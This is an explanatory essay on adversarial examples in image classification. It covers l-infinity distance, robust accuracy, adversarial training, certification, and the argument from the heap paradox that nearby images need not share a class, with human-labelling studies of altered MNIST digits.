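# Why images close in l-infinity distance need not share a class, and what robustness should mean for classifiers

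## Adversarial examples and the l-infinity distance

An image classifier assigns every image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using labelled images. They do very well on ordinary photographs. Yet someone with access to a network can usually change the label it assigns to a photograph by altering the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and they usually call a classifier robust if it assigns the same label to every image within a small distance of the original. They most often use the l-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

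This way of testing assumes that every image within the chosen distance of the original shows the same thing. Whether this is true depends on how distance is measured, how large a distance is allowed, and who or what decides what an image shows.

### An image as a list of numbers

CIFAR-10, the dataset researchers most often use to test robustness, contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1 and the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. MNIST, an older dataset of greyscale handwritten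 digits, has one value per pixel, so each image is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 numbers.

A classifier takes such a list, computes a score for each label, and returns the label with the highest score. A toy version with three input values and two labels, A and B, is enough to see how things go wrong. Let the score be

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1,

and let the answer be A when s is positive and B when it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) has a score of 0.3, so the answer is A. Now lower the first and third values by 0.1 and raise the second by 0.1. The new input is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), its score is −0.1, and the answer is B. No value moved by more than 0.1, but the score moved by 0.4, because every change pushed it the same way.

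### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that real networks fail this way. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r that label, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. An exact search is too hard for a large network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine that balances the size of the change against the network's loss, which is high when the network puts little probability on the chosen label.

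The search succeeded on every sample they tried, for all the networks they studied. In one set of photographs, changes that a viewer can hardly see made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label every picture an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures.

Random noise was far less damaging than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. So adversarial examples are rare among the images near a given one, and finding them takes a deliberate search.

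### Three ways to measure a change

Any claim about "small" changes needs a distance. Subtract one image from another, value by value, and call the resulting list of differences δ. Three distances are common:

- The **l-infinity distance** is the largest absolute difference in the list.
- The **l2 distance** is ordinary straight-line distance: square every difference, add up the squares and take the square root.
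- The **l0 distance** is the number of differences that are not zero.

The l-infinity and l2 distances can rank two changes in opposite orders. For example, we can make two altered copies of a CIFAR-10 image. In the "faint" copy, all 3,072 values move up or down by 8/255. In the "speck" copy, one value moves by 100/255 and the rest stay the same. The faint copy's l-infinity distance from the original is 8/255 ≈ 0.031, and its l2 distance is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.031 ≈ 1.74. For the speck copy, both distances are 100/255 ≈ 0.39 because only one value changes.

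| Altered copy | l-infinity | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint: all 3,072 values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| Speck: one value moves by 100/255 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1 |

The speck copy is more than twelve times as far from the original as the faint copy in l-infinity distance. In l2 distance, the faint copy is more than four times as far away as the speck copy, and it is also farther in l0 distance. The faint copy is just within the usual l-infinity limit on CIFAR-10, 8/255, which the speck copy far exceeds. The speck copy is within the usual l2 limit, 0.5, which the faint copy far exceeds.

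Szegedy and colleagues had minimised the l2 distance. The l-infinity distance became prominent with *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used it to explain why the attacks work. The explanation is a larger version of the toy example. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average size m. If each value may move by at most epsilon, the most damaging change moves every value by the full epsilon, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then changes by epsilon × m × n, which grows with the number of values even though the l-infinity distance stays at epsilon. For a CIFAR-10 image and an epsilon of 8/255, the score changes by about 96 times the average weight size.

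Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same trick to work. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, then moves every value by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network correctly labelled a picture of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change with an epsilon of 0.007, the same network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

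### The standard definition

The **epsilon-ball** of an image is the set of all inputs within epsilon of it under a given distance. Under l-infinity the ball is a box, because each value may move up or down by as much as epsilon regardless of the others. With an epsilon of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings on the 0-to-255 scale, so the box allows up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

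The **true label** of an input is the label that a hypothetical labelling oracle, which is right about every input, would give it. In practice, a panel of human viewers takes the place of the oracle, and a test image's dataset label serves as its true label.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the definition in its usual form. Let x be an image with correct label c*. A change δ turns x into an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

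1. the classifier's answer on x + δ differs from c*;
2. the size of δ, under the chosen distance, is at most epsilon.

In the toy case, with (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) correctly labelled A and epsilon set to 0.1, the input (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is an adversarial example.

Researchers choose epsilon largely by convention. For CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, it is nearly always 8/255, about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs at higher resolution, the usual value is 4/255. For MNIST, it is 0.3 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used 0.25 for MNIST, reasoning that each pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people can easily read the altered digits.

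### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy, often called clean accuracy, is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. **Robust accuracy** is the share for which the classifier gives the test label to every point in the epsilon-ball around the image. An image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels it or if the ball contains even one adversarial example.

Nobody can check 17³⁰⁷² images one by one, so researchers run attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the resulting figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where the known ones failed. Attacks can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to robustness. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposed a classifier with an internal step that jumps abruptly, which leaves gradient-based attacks with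 no useful gradient. Wang warned that a naive evaluation would give a false sense of security, and attacked the classifier through substitute models instead.

The public leaderboard RobustBench runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every entry so that scores are comparable. An ordinary network with the widely used WideResNet-28-10 design has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.00%, which means AutoAttack finds an adversarial example within 8/255 of every test image the network classified correctly.

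Defended networks do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 robust models on the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 l-infinity track and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. On 10,000 test images, that means about 640 errors without an attack and about 1,830 more under attack. The best ordinary classifiers have a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

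*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the record by suppressing small fluctuations in the internal signals of the strongest existing network, which had scored 73.71%. The newest entries on the track that Bunzel examined also date from 2024, so the top score has not changed for about two years. Before that it rose steadily. The best-known early defence, published in 2018, scores 44.04% on the same test, and by late 2020 the leading entry on RobustBench scored 65.87%.

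### Adversarial training

Nearly all of these gains rest on **adversarial training**, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with every entry of δ at most 8/255 in size.

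Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, f for the network, y for the label of the original image x, and L for the loss. The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the point in the epsilon-ball where the loss is highest. The outer minimum is ordinary training on that point.

Bartoldson and colleagues run the attack in ten steps, starting from a random point in the ball. At each step, they move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then pull back any value that is more than 8/255 from the original. They then adjust the network to lower its loss on the result. With this attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual, and they used 300 million synthetic images to reach 74%.

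Adversarial training was partly effective from the start. On MNIST, with an epsilon of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or higher, so the benefit came from searching for the worst point. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 93.17% clean and 67.86% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. The same design has zero robust accuracy after ordinary training.

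### Certified robustness

Even if every attack tried so far fails, an untried one may still succeed. **Certified robustness** is a proof that the classifier's answer is constant throughout a given epsilon-ball, so no attack within that ball can change it.

The toy classifier's weights are 2, −1 and 1, and their absolute values add up to 4. If no input value moves by more than epsilon, the score therefore cannot move by more than 4 × epsilon. At (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) the score is 0.3, so the answer stays A for every epsilon below 0.075. This certifies the input at an epsilon of 0.05, but no certificate is possible at 0.1, because the answer changes at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For deep networks the calculation is much harder, and some methods compute conservative bounds layer by layer instead. Such a method may fail to certify an image even when the answer is constant. The share of test images that are both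 correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under the best attack is an upper bound.

### The label-preservation assumption

The **label-preservation assumption** states that every input in the epsilon-ball of a test image has that image's true label.

Condition 1 of the standard definition assumes that x and x + δ have the same true label. It compares the classifier's answer on the altered image, x + δ, with c*, the label of the original image, x. But a classifier makes a mistake on x + δ only when its answer differs from the true label of x + δ, which the definition doesn't use. This omission is harmless if the assumption holds. In the toy case, the classifier's answer on (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) counts as an error because someone labelled (0.6, 0.2, 0.3) as A, although no one has labelled (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

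Szegedy and colleagues wrote early in their paper that a network should withstand small perturbations because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Later they wrote, more cautiously, that imperceptibly small changes do not normally alter the class. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the assumption for changes too small for a sensor to record. They described adversarial training as replacing a human labeler with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". In the training formula, the copied label is y, which stays fixed while δ ranges over the whole ball.

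Robust accuracy assumes that every image in the l-infinity ball around a test image shares that image's true label, because it compares the classifier's answer on each of them with that one label. A certificate shows only that the classifier's answer is constant within the ball, which doesn't require this assumption. Counting the certificate as a success does require it, because a constant answer is correct throughout the ball only if the true label is also constant there.

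## Why closeness cannot guarantee a shared class

The label-preservation assumption is about the images around a test image, but researchers often justify it with the broader principle that any two images within epsilon of each other share a class. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example using a "semantic distance" between two images that is small enough for them to "share the same ground truth". It then uses l-infinity as that distance, although l-infinity does not measure similarity in meaning.

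Simple arithmetic proves that the broader principle is false for every epsilon that allows an image to change at all. The proof doesn't refute the narrower assumption about test images, but it means that assumption needs its own evidence.

### From a cat to a dog in 32 steps

Suppose we fade a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat into one of a dog in 32 equal steps. Image 0 is the cat, image 32 is the dog, and image k mixes k parts dog with 32 − k parts cat. If a pixel value is 40 in the cat and 200 in the dog, it rises by 5 levels at each step. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, so none changes by more than 255/32 levels per step, which is just under 8. Rounding to whole levels never makes a change larger than 8. Each image is therefore within 8/255 of the one before it in l-infinity distance.

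The principle implies that image 1 is a cat, because image 0 is a cat and image 1 is within epsilon of it. Image 2 is within epsilon of image 1, so it must be a cat too. After 32 applications, the principle implies that image 32 is a cat, but image 32 is the photograph of the dog. On MNIST, where the usual epsilon is 0.3, four steps of 0.25 turn any digit into any other.

Suppose each of the 33 images has one label, starting with "cat" and ending with "dog". Wherever the label first changes, the images on either side of the change are within epsilon of each other but have different labels. The same argument works for any two images of the same size, so if images within epsilon of each other always shared a class, all images of that size would belong to one class.

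### One level in one value

Shrinking epsilon doesn't guarantee a shared class. We can turn the cat image into the dog image by changing one value by one level at a time. With 3,072 values, this takes at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 changes. Since the first image is labeled cat and the last is labeled dog, some step between them must change the label, even though it changes only one value by one level.

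Changing one value by one level gives the smallest possible distance between two different images under l-infinity, l2 or l0. So the principle that close images share a class fails for every labeller that gives each image one label and uses at least two labels, whether the labeller is a network, a person, a panel or the labelling oracle. It also fails for any other distance under which such a change is small, including distances designed to match human perception.

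There are many such pairs. Suppose the cat and the dog differ in every value. We can start changing values at any of the 3,072 positions, continue in order, and wrap around from the last to the first. These 3,072 routes share no images except the cat and the dog, so each route contains a different pair.

The argument doesn't show how common these pairs are among all images, and they may be rare. Suppose a viewer sorts single-pixel grey images into "dark" (levels 0 to 127) and "light" (levels 128 to 255). With an epsilon of 8 levels, the ball around any level from 120 to 135 contains both dark and light images. For the other 240 levels, every image in the ball has the same class. Closeness guarantees a shared class only away from the border, so we can't tell which images have this guarantee without knowing where the border is.

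### A "no class" label and degrees of membership

Many images in the middle of the fade don't clearly show either animal, so a labeller could answer "no class". This label replaces one border with two, so on the slow route the first image not labelled "cat" still differs from a cat by one level in one value. If the "no class" zone is wide enough, no cat is within epsilon of a dog. But robust accuracy requires the test label throughout the ball, and the ball around a cat near the edge of the zone contains images whose true label is "no class".

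Another option is to let class membership come in degrees, as in Zadeh's 1965 theory of fuzzy sets. The degree to which an image is a cat could fall from 1 to 0 by about 0.03 at each of the 32 steps. The chain argument wouldn't then refute the claim that close images have similar degrees of membership.

Robust accuracy needs something stronger, though. Marking a classifier's answer right or wrong requires a rule for turning degrees into labels, such as "cat if the degree is above 0.5", and that rule creates a border. There is also a border between images that are cats to degree 1 and those that are cats to any lower degree.

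Degrees of truth also face a logical problem. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, truth and logic*, argued that extending the usual truth tables beyond true and false fails because of "penumbral connections", the logical ties between borderline statements. For example, suppose an image is a cat to degree 0.5 and a dog to degree 0.5. "It is a cat and it is a dog" should be false, because nothing is both. "It is a cat and it is a cat" should be true to degree 0.5. But any rule that computes the degree of an "and" statement from the degrees of its parts must give both statements the same degree.

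### The paradox of the heap

The chain argument is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap. Williamson (2016) explains that if removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, we can keep removing grains until we have a heap of no grains. That seems ridiculous, so removing one grain must sometimes turn a heap into something that isn't one, which also seems ridiculous.

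According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, one condition for a sorites argument is that we can construct a suitable series. Digital images meet this condition easily because we can write down every image in the series. Theories of vagueness differ on what happens in the middle of the series, but none of the main ones supports the principle that close images always share a class.

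Williamson defends **epistemicism**, the view that words like "heap" and "cat" have exact borders that nobody can know. On this view, every image has one correct label, and one particular change among the 783,360 turns a cat into something else. Wright (1995) argued in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists must make a case that these sharp cut-offs exist and explain why we can't locate them. A related objection, from NYU seminar notes, is that it is unclear how the way people use "can make a heap" could pick out one particular number of grains.

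Williamson explains our ignorance using "margin for error" principles. In the ordinary form in the NYU notes, if someone knows that something is true, it is also true in all sufficiently similar situations. For images, this means that if a viewer knows an image shows a cat, every sufficiently similar image also shows a cat.

This principle looks a lot like the label-preservation assumption, and the chain argument doesn't refute it. The similar images have to be cats, but the viewer doesn't have to know that they are, so we can't apply the principle to them in turn. If the principle is right, it gives some support to the assumption for test images that people recognise easily. But it doesn't determine how large the margin is in pixel values, and there's no reason to expect 8/255.

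Fine proposed **supervaluationism** instead of extended truth tables. It considers every acceptable way of making a vague word precise, and a statement is true if it is true under all of them. An image halfway along the fade is a cat under some and not under others. In *Supervaluationism without Gaps*, Roberts (2013) describes the usual version of the theory, on which "this is a cat" is neither true nor false of such an image, but argues that the central idea doesn't force this conclusion.

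Every precise meaning of "cat" has a border somewhere along the chain, so some pair of neighbours differs in class, even though no particular pair differs under every meaning. On this view there are many acceptable labelling oracles, and a test image's label is safe only if they all agree on it throughout the image's ball.

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) assume a unique human classification function, which defines an exact "true" decision boundary. In their theory, a nearby image is adversarial only if the network's answer changes and the human label doesn't. This definition avoids the closeness principle, but it relies on a function that nobody can compute. For their experiments, they used standard attacks and the test image's label.

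### Images that nobody can tell apart

The principle that two images share a class if nobody can tell them apart has a similar problem, though it is harder to deny. Being indistinguishable isn't transitive, so A can look the same as B, and B the same as C, while A and C look different.

In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (CVPR 2025), Kamberov worked out what this means for classifiers. Following Williamson, Kamberov counts two inputs as indiscriminable to a person at a given time if the person can't then use the knowledge that they are distinct. Kamberov calls different inputs that are indiscriminable "Doppelgängers".

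One of Kamberov's examples is Weber's law, under which people notice a difference between two stimuli only if their ratio is large enough. Suppose the threshold for brightness is 2%. Then people can't tell 100 from 101.5, or 101.5 from 103, but they can tell 100 from 103. *Golyadkin's torment* (Kamberov, 2024), a longer version of the work, adds an example from hearing. William Preyer's experiments in the 1870s suggested that listeners can't tell a pure tone from neighbouring tones within a certain range, and that the width of the range depends on the tone.

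A classifier has an "adversarial Doppelgänger" when it gives different labels to two inputs that people can't tell apart. In Kamberov's example, the network MobileNetV2 labelled one picture of a cat "tabby" and another "Persian", though most people can't distinguish the two pictures. According to Kamberov, most known adversarial examples aren't Doppelgängers, because people can readily tell the altered image from the original.

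Kamberov puts two inputs in the same group if a chain of Doppelgängers joins them, and uses these groups to find out when a classifier can avoid these failures. A classifier that never separates Doppelgängers must give every member of a group the same label, so it can't use more labels than there are groups. With three groups, for example, a classifier can avoid every failure if it uses two labels but not if it uses four.

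If chains join all the inputs, there is only one group, and any classifier that uses two or more labels must give different labels to some pair that people can't tell apart. Kamberov says that such a classification problem is not well defined and that robust training cannot solve it. Sorting brightnesses under Weber's law is one such problem.

It seems very plausible that nobody can see a change of one level in one value of a CIFAR-10 image. If so, a chain of at most 783,360 such changes joins any image to any other, and no one can see the difference between one step and the next. Even a human panel that labels the two ends of a chain differently must then give different labels to some pair of images that its members can't tell apart. The share of the panel voting "cat" may fall gradually along the chain, but the majority still has to flip at some step.

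If every one-level change is invisible, looking the same can't be transitive, because the cat and the dog at the ends of the chain look different. Yet much research on visual metamers, which are physically different images that look the same, assumes transitivity. If that assumption held, each image and its Doppelgängers would form a separate group, and classifiers without these failures could exist.

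Kamberov also warns that a "no class" label can create new failures. If a training set contains only part of a group, and the classifier labels all unfamiliar inputs "NA", then some input labelled "NA" will be indistinguishable from a training input with an ordinary label.

For well-defined problems, Kamberov finds that high accuracy and this kind of robustness go together. Suppose that each class makes up 10% of all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, and that every input's Doppelgängers make up at least 0.1%. If a classifier gets more than 99% of each class right, its mistakes within a class make up less than 0.1% of all inputs, too few to fill any input's set of Doppelgängers. Every mistake therefore has a correctly labelled Doppelgänger, and the only way to remove these failures of robustness is to remove the mistakes. The 0.1% is a very strong assumption for photographs, though,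 since the chance that a random photograph looks identical to a given one is close to zero.

### Limiting the principle to typical images

Robust accuracy needs only a restricted version of the closeness principle, the label-preservation assumption, which covers the neighbours of *typical* images such as test photographs. The neighbours don't have to be typical themselves. If they always were, the assumption would apply to each neighbour in turn, and the chain would start again.

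The restricted principle can be true only if typical images of different classes are more than 2 × epsilon apart. Suppose a typical cat image and a typical dog image differ by at most 16 levels in every value. The image halfway between them is within 8 levels of both, so the principle would make it both a cat and a dog.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the best-known defence of the restricted principle. An ordinary 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. They argued that it isn't rational for a classifier to respond differently to two inputs if every difference between them is smaller than this precision. They therefore expected both inputs to get the same class in "problems with well-separated classes", if epsilon is small enough for the sensor or storage to discard.

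The argument is convincing for changes that small, but it doesn't apply to the values of epsilon that researchers use. Two different 8-bit images are always at least 1/255 apart. The usual CIFAR-10 limit is eight times that distance, and 0.3 on MNIST is more than 76 times. The argument better fits the panda misclassified as a gibbon, because its epsilon of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts the pixel values.

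The argument also requires well-separated classes, with the images we care about far from any border between them. Before a camera rounds the light it records, steps of a thousandth of a level can turn an image of a cat into an image of a dog, so even a difference smaller than the camera's precision can cross a border.

The justification for allowing larger changes on MNIST is that each pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink". If every value were exactly 0 or 1, a change of up to 0.3 would leave blank pixels at or below 0.3 and inked ones at or above 0.7, so rounding would recover the original digit exactly. But people don't round pixels before reading a digit, so they may read the altered image differently.

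### Measuring the distance between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested whether classes are well separated in four datasets. They call classes **r-separated** if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using l-infinity distance.

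Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the smallest distances they found. The restricted principle requires the last column, the training distance divided by epsilon, to be above 2.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance ÷ epsilon |
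|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

All four datasets pass. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by about 54 levels in at least one value, and balls of radius 8/255 around two images can meet only if no value differs by more than 16 levels. MNIST would pass even at the more usual epsilon of 0.3, with a ratio of about 2.5.

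Yang and colleagues left out a handful of images. From SVHN, they removed a very noisy example and a picture that appears twice in the training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates with different labels and two very noisy examples.

They then proved that if classes are r-separated, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. This classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. Suppose x is a cat image and an altered copy is less than r away from it. The copy then has a cat, x, less than r away. Every dog is at least 2r from x, so every dog is more than r from the copy. The classifier therefore still labels the copy "cat".

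Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle, and that current training methods cause the trade-off between them. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier constructed an artificial dataset on which any highly accurate classifier must be vulnerable to l-infinity changes. Yang and colleagues replied that this result requires an epsilon of at least 2r, far more than researchers use on real images.

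They also checked that ordinary network designs can represent such a classifier. When they trained networks on the test images, accuracy under attack was 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Without the test images, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached about 93% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 43.5% on the test images. Their best method reached 52.3% on the test images with the help of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

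Better training may not be enough to close this gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that a robust and accurate classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from data. The paper describes a family of tasks in which the sign of one input value always gives the right label, so a learning algorithm can easily find a perfectly accurate classifier. Each task also has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, but that doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can find it from examples.

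### The images between the samples

The theorem shows that some classifier can give the test label throughout every ball, but neither the theorem nor the measured distances show that the test label is the true label throughout every ball. The distances are between images in a dataset, and almost all the images in the ball around a test image aren't in any dataset.

Suppose a dataset of the one-pixel images from earlier contains three dark images, at levels 20, 60 and 125, and two light ones, at levels 200 and 240. The closest images from different classes in the dataset are 75 levels apart, more than nine times an epsilon of 8. But the true border is between 127 and 128, so the ball around 125 contains six light images, from 128 to 133.

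A nearest-class classifier built from only these five images has its border halfway between 125 and 200. It mislabels every level from 128 to 162 as dark, yet its robust accuracy is 100%. A classifier that correctly labels all 256 levels has a robust accuracy of only 80%, because its label changes inside the ball around 125.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their theorem is about all the images a source could produce, whereas their measurements cover only the images in the datasets. They add that even if images of different classes can be very close, such pairs are rare enough not to appear in the test sets. This rarity is a good reason to expect high accuracy on ordinary photographs. But an attacker can also use images that a camera is unlikely to produce, and robust accuracy covers those images too.

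They also suggest that images of different categories, such as dogs, cats and pandas, will generally be r-separated for some r above zero. This can be true of the photographs people actually take. But if every possible 8-bit image has a label, then by the one-level argument 2r can't be more than 1/255.

A large l-infinity distance is also weak evidence that two images are far from a shared border, because a single pixel value can produce it. The speck copy described earlier, with one value moved by 100 levels, is 0.39 from its original. That is almost twice the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels, even though the speck doesn't change the image's class. The distances in the table may therefore reflect how thinly a dataset covers the space of possible images as much as where its classes end.

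Checking whether the true label stays the same throughout a ball requires looking for images in the ball that people would label differently. Researchers have found such images for handwritten digits.

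## Small changes that turn one digit into another

Most research on adversarial examples studies classifiers that respond to changes people ignore. The direct evidence against the assumption that small changes preserve an image's label came from researchers studying the opposite failure, in which a classifier ignores changes that people respond to.

### Changing the picture but not the scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much of an image a network can ignore. They built an invertible network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to recover the exact image from that list. Only the few numbers that serve as class scores (ten for MNIST, 1,000 for ImageNet) decide the label.

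Jacobsen and colleagues combined a network's scores for one image with its remaining outputs for a second image, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image has exactly the same scores as the first, so the network assigns each label the same probability as it did for the first image, but to a person it looks like the second. They could combine almost any content with any set of scores this way.

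The network mislabelled 29.5% of the ImageNet validation images, which puts it between two standard designs, ResNet50 (24.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%). Ordinary networks can't be run backwards, so Jacobsen and colleagues tested one of them, ResNet152, by searching for images with matching scores, and found the same failure.

They blamed the usual training loss, which rewards a network for using features that predict the label but doesn't require it to use all of them. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that revealed the digit's class. A standard network made no errors on the training digits but got 73.8% of test digits wrong when they lacked the extra pixel. The invertible network got 57.1% wrong, and a new loss that penalised it for leaving label information in the unused numbers reduced this to 34.7%.

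Jacobsen and colleagues introduced the term **invariance-based adversarial example** for an altered image whose true label has changed while the classifier's answer has not. In the more familiar **sensitivity-based adversarial example**, the classifier's answer changes and the true label supposedly doesn't. Their definition of the invariance-based kind doesn't limit the size of the change, so their results aren't evidence about whether true labels change inside an epsilon-ball.

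### Adding a limit and a "garbage" label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, defined a version with a limit. Their labelling oracle gives each input either a class from the list or a "garbage" label, which is for inputs that don't show any of the classes. Suppose a classifier labels an image x correctly. An altered image x* is then an invariance-based adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

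1. the classifier gives x* the same label as x;
2. the oracle gives x* a different label from x, and that label isn't "garbage";
3. x* is within epsilon of x.

The second condition requires the image to become a different digit, so a 3 smeared until nobody can read it doesn't count. But the label-preservation assumption fails there too, since the smeared image is no longer a 3. Counting only invariance-based examples therefore understates how often the assumption fails.

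A year earlier, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the same five researchers described a simple case, a classifier that rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1 before classifying the digit. Rounding undoes any change of up to 0.3 to a purely black-and-white digit, so this classifier is automatically certified as robust to changes of that size.

Suppose someone adds the extra strokes of a 4 to such a 1, at a brightness of 0.3. A person can see the faint strokes and may read a 4, but the certificate covers this image too.

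### Searching for the nearest different digit

To find out how often this happens, Tramèr and colleagues needed altered digits that people would relabel. Their automated method, which the 2019 paper describes in detail, doesn't consult any classifier. For an l-infinity limit, it has four steps:

1. Take a test digit, such as a 1.
2. Collect training digits with a different label. The researchers chose target digits that gave convincing results, always pairing a 1 with a 7 or a 4.
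3. Rotate each of these by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. Keep the version closest to the test digit.
4. Move every pixel of the test digit towards that version, by at most epsilon.

The third step is there because a slight shift to the left can put two otherwise similar digits far apart in pixel values. For this step, the researchers assumed that small shifts and rotations don't change what a digit is, and they checked this with human viewers.

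They also built examples for the l0 distance, which counts how many pixels change. The method finds the pixels that differ substantially between the test digit and its closest match, and groups them into clusters. It then tries every combination of clusters, because some differences are irrelevant to the class. For example, turning an 8 into a 3 requires removing the strokes on the left, but not copying the exact length of the 3's tail. A generative network, trained to produce digits, selects the most convincing candidate. This step halved the number of changed pixels, and the final examples changed 25.9 of 784 pixels on average.

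Tramèr and colleagues also made l-infinity examples by hand. They have published the code and a set of finished images, so readers can judge the automated examples for themselves.

### How often people changed the label

Forty people labelled the images. In the 2019 account, each person labelled 100, half of them unaltered MNIST digits and the rest a mixture of l0 and l-infinity examples. For 98 of the 100 unaltered digits used, everyone who saw the digit labelled it correctly. More than 90% were right about the other two.

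The altered digits had these success rates, where success means that people gave the image a new label:

| Distance and limit | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| l0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |

The paper's criterion for agreement is that at least 70% of the people who saw an image gave it the same label. The 2019 paper's counts suggest that the headline figures use a looser rule. Of the 100 automated l-infinity examples at 0.3, people agreed on a new label for 14 and on the original label for 74, with no agreement on the other 12. The headline 21% seems to count every image for which the most common answer was a new label. The l0 figures are 48% under the 70% rule and 55% under the looser one. With only 100 images, sampling error is also about four percentage points either way.

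Even 14% violates the label-preservation assumption, which allows no exceptions. The true share is probably higher, because a failed attempt doesn't show that a ball contains no relabelled image. At a distance of 0.4, the automated method succeeded on 37% of images and people working by hand succeeded on 88%, so the automated method missed most cases.

These figures limit how high robust accuracy should be. If the hand-made examples are representative, a classifier that labels every image as people do would change its answer somewhere within l-infinity distance 0.4 of at least 88% of test digits, so its robust accuracy could be at most 12%. At distance 0.3, it could be at most 74%.

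### A certificate for the wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a limit of 0.4, meaning that 87% of test digits are both correctly classified and certified. The network's labels matched people's labels on only 60% of the automated examples at 0.4 (the paper's introduction gives this figure, and its results section gives 63%). The labels matched on 12% of the hand-made examples, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

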